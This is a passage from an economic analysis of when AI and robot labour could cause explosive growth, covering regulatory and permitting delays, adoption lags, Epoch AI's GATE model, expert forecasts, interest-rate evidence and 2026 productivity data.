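In New York the obstacle is political. State law requires a licensed driver with a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026, after taxi and rideshare drivers opposed it and the legislature would not support it, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of the year, but $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed campaign about insurance, not driverless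 cars, according to Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (2026).

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that Massachusetts dropped a similar provision under pressure from a union that represents 70,000 app drivers. These two cases are better evidence than California that regulation can hold back a machine that works, because neither state based its decision on how well the cars drive.

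Dockworkers have delayed automation for longer. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, but more than thirty years later the union contract for ports on the US East and Gulf coasts still forbids fully automated equipment. The workers struck for three days in October 2024, partly over this clause, and won a contract that runs until 2030. On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union accepted automation in 2008, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated.

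Such agreements can last because automating a port now gains employers too little to justify a long strike. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2018 that automated terminals had operating costs 15 to 35% lower than ordinary ones but were 7 to 15% less productive. Employers might accept a long strike if machines could unload a ship at a tenth of the cost, so the contracts are weak evidence about whether they would last if machines were far better than today's.

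### Safety standards and permits

An ordinary robot arm stops safely when someone cuts its power, but a humanoid robot falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. Existing standards for industrial robots do not cover this hazard, so the International Organization for Standardization began drafting a separate one, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance. Until factories have such a standard to follow, the cautious choice is to keep humanoids away from people, as warehouses did with Agility Robotics' Digit in 2025.

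Savings from falling robot prices would soon exceed the fixed cost of fences and sensors. Keeping people away from the robots is a bigger obstacle, because many of the jobs that humanoids are meant to do involve working next to people.

New plants and power lines need permits. John VerWey of Georgetown University found in 2021 that the time to build a chip plant in the United States had risen from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Power lines take longer. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and started building in 2023.

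A five-year wait for permits may delay growth only once. Owners who expect to need a hundred factories can apply for all of them early, and no steel or machinery stands idle while officials read the applications. The number of applications that officials can handle is a harder limit, and if it never rises, it restricts growth much as a shortage of land would. If officials approve the same amount of new construction every year, and that amount enlarges the capital stock by 60% in the first year, the stock grows by 38% in the second year, 27% in the third and 9% in the tenth.

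Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues more broadly that anyone who expects explosive growth to overcome such bottlenecks is implicitly forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year. Hammond replies that China started much poorer and could catch up. China's record therefore doesn't show whether a rich country could overcome these bottlenecks. AI could read applications as quickly as owners file them, but public hearings and lawsuits would still take people's time, and a government would have to change the law to remove them.

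### Laws on AI itself

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts in machines. The duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products. An amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In a growth model, the duties mostly add costs for documentation, testing and human oversight. The oversight could matter most if it requires a person for every few machines.

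The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, goes much further, but it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave room for machine labour, because a robot would not need superhuman intelligence to do a bricklayer's job. The pause would matter more for growth, since no existing robot can do that job.

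### How long firms take to adopt

Adoption can be slow even where the law allows it. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, although the lag was shorter for newer ones. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in 1892, but the American company AT&T did not replace its last manual one until 1978. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in US factories in 1899 and only about half by 1920, because owners got little benefit from them without redesigning their factories.

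Firms have taken up AI faster, at least if any reported use counts as adoption. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 9% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, and about 18% reported using it for some business purpose around the start of 2026. Part of this increase came from the broader wording of the question. The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

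Many firms have adopted AI without yet seeing gains from it. Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries for a study published in February 2026. About 70% of the firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census figures, partly because small firms dominate the Census survey. But more than 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before AI agents could finish a day's work on their own, so the next round of surveys will be more informative.

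Binder expects machine workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because hiring one would be more like hiring a skilled person than like installing equipment. This argument is good when applied to AI that can do a whole job, since the firm would not have to redesign the work around it. It is weaker for AI that can do only part of a job, which would have to fit in with the people who do the rest. Factories and telephone companies took so long to adopt new technology because they had to rearrange work in this way.

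The effect of the lag depends on the size of the eventual gain. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold. If that increase took 17 years, growth would average about 30% a year. If it took 50 years, growth would average less than 10%. They accept that long delays are possible and could prevent explosive growth.

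### Can one country hold back?

Binder thinks regulation will slow machine labour but almost certainly not stop it. If one American state keeps robots out, owners will build in the next state. If the United States refuses the technology and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industry. Even if both refuse, they have to stop every other country from adopting it, and the temptation to adopt it grows as the gains grow.

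Erdil and Besiroglu similarly judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had given up the bans by the 1840s. The episode shows that a country can't easily keep a useful technology from others, but it is weak evidence of whether countries will turn one down, because England wanted the machines for itself and the countries that received them were eager to use them.

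Many countries have turned down useful technologies for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s. Italy and Germany closed all their reactors while neighbouring France got most of its electricity from nuclear power. San Francisco and London have restricted new housing for generations, although homes there sell for far more than they cost to build. The restrictions stayed even when builders moved to places like Texas. Nearly every country lets only licensed doctors practise medicine. Airliners still carry two pilots, and in 2025 Europe's aviation regulator concluded that nobody had shown that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise would be as safe.

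Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI offers much more than nuclear power did, including military power, so nuclear weapons are the better comparison. They call control of those weapons quite imperfect, but only nine countries have them after eighty years, far fewer than many governments once feared. If restraint on machine labour worked equally well, most of the world would go without it for a long time.

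Whether a product can be traded matters as well as the size of the gain. A patient in Boston can't easily use a doctor in another country, and a commuter in Manhattan can't use a taxi service in Phoenix. Local voters can therefore keep restrictions on such services without losing the business to a rival. But a country with looser rules can make steel and robots and export them. Binder's argument is strong for the industries that build machines but weak for care, transport and other local services. Some restrictions on local services have started to loosen, though. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which AI renews routine prescriptions without a doctor.

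Governments that wanted to restrain industry would probably have to do it by controlling chips. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that large training runs are easy to find today, but the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 9 to 16 months as software improves. After ten years, a training run would need between about 180 and 10,000 times less computing, so a limit on large runs would stop working. Running the robots would be harder to hide, because hundreds of millions of them would need large data centres. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, so a few governments could hold back everyone else as long as they agreed with each other and nobody else learned to make the machines.

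If a single country got the robots and the chips, the rest of the world would not gain much time by refusing them. A country that started with 1% of world output and doubled its output every two years would match the world's current output after about 13 years, provided it could import enough ore and energy.

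## From conditional predictions to calendar dates

Binder's four to five years for the first doubling begin whenever machines become able to do the work. Jones and Tonetti's 2060 also depends on an assumed starting date. Turning either result into a forecast requires a realistic estimate of that date.

In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will cause explosive growth this century. He got this figure by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough by a chance of more than one third that growth then explodes. He also saw at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would double only about every 50 years, a growth rate of 1.4% a year.

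Two years later, Davidson built a model that estimates when AI will reach certain capabilities, based on the computing power used to train it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess, in the version on Open Philanthropy's website, was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective computing, and the model's median time for that increase was three years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 as the median date for AI that could do all cognitive work, based on simulations that randomly vary the uncertain inputs.

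That date implies a higher probability than the 2021 estimate. If human-level AI has at least a 50% chance of arriving in time, instead of 30%, the same multiplication gives at least a 17% chance of explosive growth.

### How GATE turns spending into automation

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) uses the same approach but calculates AI spending within the model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

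At early 2025 prices, a dollar's worth of chips performs about 10^18 operations a year. The model assumes that chips cost more when computing power is added faster. With its default settings, adding as much computing power in one year as the world already has makes chips ten times as expensive, and adding twice as much makes them 39 times as expensive. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year without any such rise in price, so the default settings probably overstate this effect.

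Investment also pays for research. Software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year, and computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Growth in both slows as they approach their limits, which by default are 10,000 times today's level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

GATE ranks tasks by the size of the training run, the computation that produces an AI model, that AI needs before it can do them. Machines do 10% of tasks at the start and can do all of them after a run of 10^36.5 effective operations. AI can also manage harder tasks by working longer on each one, which is worth a training run about 300 times as large. A run of 10^34 is therefore enough, though the hardest tasks are then expensive to run. These are the sizes that the default settings imply, compared with the largest run at the start of 2025, which took about 5 × 10^25 operations:

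| Share of tasks AI can do | Training run needed, compared with early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Just over 10% | 230 times |
| 30% | 4,800 times |
| 50% | 100,000 times |
| 100% | 200 million times |

At 2025 prices and with 2025 software, completing the last row's run in a year would take chips worth about 90 times world output, so most of the increase has to come from better chips and software.

AI workers and people produce output together, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. An imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to give households the best consumption over time.

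### The dates GATE produces

With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) helped to build the model, but in *AI and explosive growth redux* they call this extremely unlikely. The growth is so fast because the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 125 times the model's starting level of $200 billion. The planner knows for certain that AI will eventually do every task. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth an enormous investment.

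Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's predictions less extreme by making investors unsure how far automation can go and by reducing the return to research. This lowered the first year's investment only to 15% of output. When they also prevented workers from changing tasks, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. Without these changes, growth passed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it could do somewhere between 50 and 70% of them.

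These results show that weak links of GATE's strength don't prevent fast growth, but they are poor evidence about when such growth would occur. Real investors have not behaved like the planner, and Potlogea and Ho can't say exactly why. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, claims more cautiously that, even under conservative assumptions, the world could build enough effective computing to automate most tasks within two decades. The documentation states that the outputs are conditional and are not Epoch AI's forecasts.

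According to the documentation, the most important inputs are the computing needed for full automation, how early partial automation begins, and the returns to hardware and software research. The computing requirement is extremely uncertain, with a plausible range from 10^33 to 10^41. The default of 10^36.5 comes from Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution.

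A simpler calculation shows how this range affects the date. It assumes that the trends in GATE's documentation continue from the start of 2025. Each year, the largest training run uses about 3.2 times as many operations as the year before, while software and hardware improve at their starting rates until software reaches its limit. The last column gives the value of the chips needed to complete the final run in one year.

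| Effective operations for full automation | Date on current trends | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2031 | $16 billion |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 2036 | $1 trillion |
| 10^41 | 2042 | $245 trillion |

The first two rows are affordable. The third would cost more than the world produces in a year, so the trend would end before then. If spending on the run stopped rising at $10 trillion, better hardware would take until the mid-2050s to make up the difference.

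There is little evidence for any particular row. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. By 2025, the largest training run had used 50 times as many, and AI still could not do every job. Matching the brain's computation is not enough without equally good software and training data, and nobody knows how much extra computation would make up for worse software or data. GATE omits training data and the time spent moving data between chips. That time could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. With GATE's default settings, the final run would still be 10^30 operations even with perfect software.

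GATE does not model robots, which is its biggest gap for machine labour. It assumes that AI on a server can replace a person at every task, including physical tasks such as bricklaying. Its date for full automation is therefore closer to a date for automating office work, and physical work would take longer to automate unless robots were ready at the same time.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of computing but doubted that one fixed number can describe how people and AI work together. AI might at first make experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work for them, then later supervise or replace them. Golub also pointed out that new tasks for people may appear as old ones disappear, which GATE does not allow. But GATE also holds technology outside AI fixed, which makes its growth too slow.

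### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on AI and the US economy that ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public.

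The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, yet forecast growth of only 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The median respondent also expected a small decline in the share of people who work or look for work, about what an ageing population alone would cause.

Strikingly, even the median employee of an AI company expected so little, though the two groups of AI experts had only 52 people in total. But someone who thinks that growth has a one in ten chance of reaching 30% can still give 2.5% as a median forecast, so the survey doesn't contradict Davidson's 10%. The experts forecast much larger effects when Karger and colleagues asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks but full automation is still not reached.

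Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work differ far more. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) collects several:

| Who | What they forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| About 1,800 users of the forecasting site Metaculus | General AI | July 2033 |
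| Panel of 43 professional forecasters | General AI | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 |

The dates in the first two rows should be nearly the same, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation made up of those tasks. The researchers' answers depended so much on wording that neither date deserves much confidence. The survey was also done before researchers at the leading AI companies largely stopped writing their own code. If repeated today, it would probably give earlier dates, at least for cognitive work.

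### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which exclude inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save, so in both cases lenders can charge more. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong.

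The Ramsey formula used earlier for saving gives the size of the effect. Solved for the interest rate, it reads r = ρ + ηg. If people discount the future by 1% a year and η is 1.5, growth of 2% a year goes with a real rate of 4%, and continuous growth of 30% with a rate of 46%. Those figures apply when everyone is certain about growth. For an uncertain future, the same theory values a bond by averaging what its payment would be worth to its owner in each possible case. Suppose that growth may jump from 2% to 30% after 20 years:

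| Chance that growth jumps | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 11.3% |
| 100% | 18.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because investors buy the bond mainly for the case in which growth stays slow. If growth explodes, they will be so rich that the payment will hardly matter. A 10% chance of extinction would have almost the same effect, since nobody would be alive to receive the payment.

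Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within 20 years. They are very weak evidence against investors giving it a 10% probability, which would raise rates by only about 0.3 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily move rates by that much. If investors also see some chance of long stagnation, which Davidson took seriously too, that would pull rates down and make the effect even harder to detect.

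Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes another problem, which is that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI produced more of the same goods, an extra dollar would be less valuable in the future, as the formula assumes. But AI might instead bring goods that no money can buy today, such as a cure for dementia. People might then save more to afford them, and interest rates could fall.

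### Productivity and pay in 2026

If machine labour were already spreading through the economy, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. US productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures are erratic, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Productivity in manufacturing, where robots should have the most effect, grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the quarter.

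US productivity growth also looks ordinary over longer periods. It has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. This is faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years, but Newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* notes that it equals the average since 1947. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, the latest revision shows that growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025. The official figure for 2025 is therefore below Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7%.

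The labour share has changed more. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, less than half as much as productivity. Models of automation predict this, but the share has been falling for decades. A shift of income towards owners without faster growth could also have other causes, such as weaker competition between firms.

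These data are strong evidence against GATE's default path. US output in this sector was only 2.3% higher than a year earlier, and nothing suggests that the world economy is about to grow by 23%. They are much weaker evidence about a take-off in the 2030s, because in many of the models productivity changes little until machines can do most tasks.

### Adding up a date

A rough forecast of when machine labour becomes abundant is the date when machines can do all human work, plus the years needed to build enough of them for output to double, plus any delay from regulation. With the researchers' date of 2047, a six-year build-out and a three-year regulatory delay, the forecast is 2056. The next table changes one input at a time. Its longest build-out, 15 years, is the middle of the range that the Asterisk participant gave for reaching hundreds of millions of robots. The regulatory delays are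 only illustrations.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all human work | 2033 | 2047 | 2116 | 2042 to 2125 |
| Build-out | 4 years | 6 years | 15 years | 2054 to 2065 |
| Regulatory delay | None | 3 years | 10 years | 2053 to 2063 |

The estimated date of abundance varies by 83 years depending on the capability date, compared with 11 years for the build-out and 10 for regulation. Much of the 83-year range comes from the doubtful 2116 date, but the capability date still matters most without it. Moving from the Metaculus date to the researchers' date for every task changes the estimate by 14 years, and the professional forecasters' median, which is later than 2070, would put abundance after 2079.

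Adding the periods together can also overstate the wait. Firms can build factories while regulators are still deciding, and if the three-year regulatory delay ran entirely alongside the build-out, the middle date would be 2053. Investors who see full automation coming may also start building before it arrives. On the other hand, if the Metaculus forecasters have only cognitive work in mind, 2033 is too early a starting point for robots.

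Build-out and regulation matter more if AI advances quickly. The nine years they add make up more than half of the wait from now until machine labour is abundant if machines can do all human work in 2033, but less than a third if that happens in 2047.
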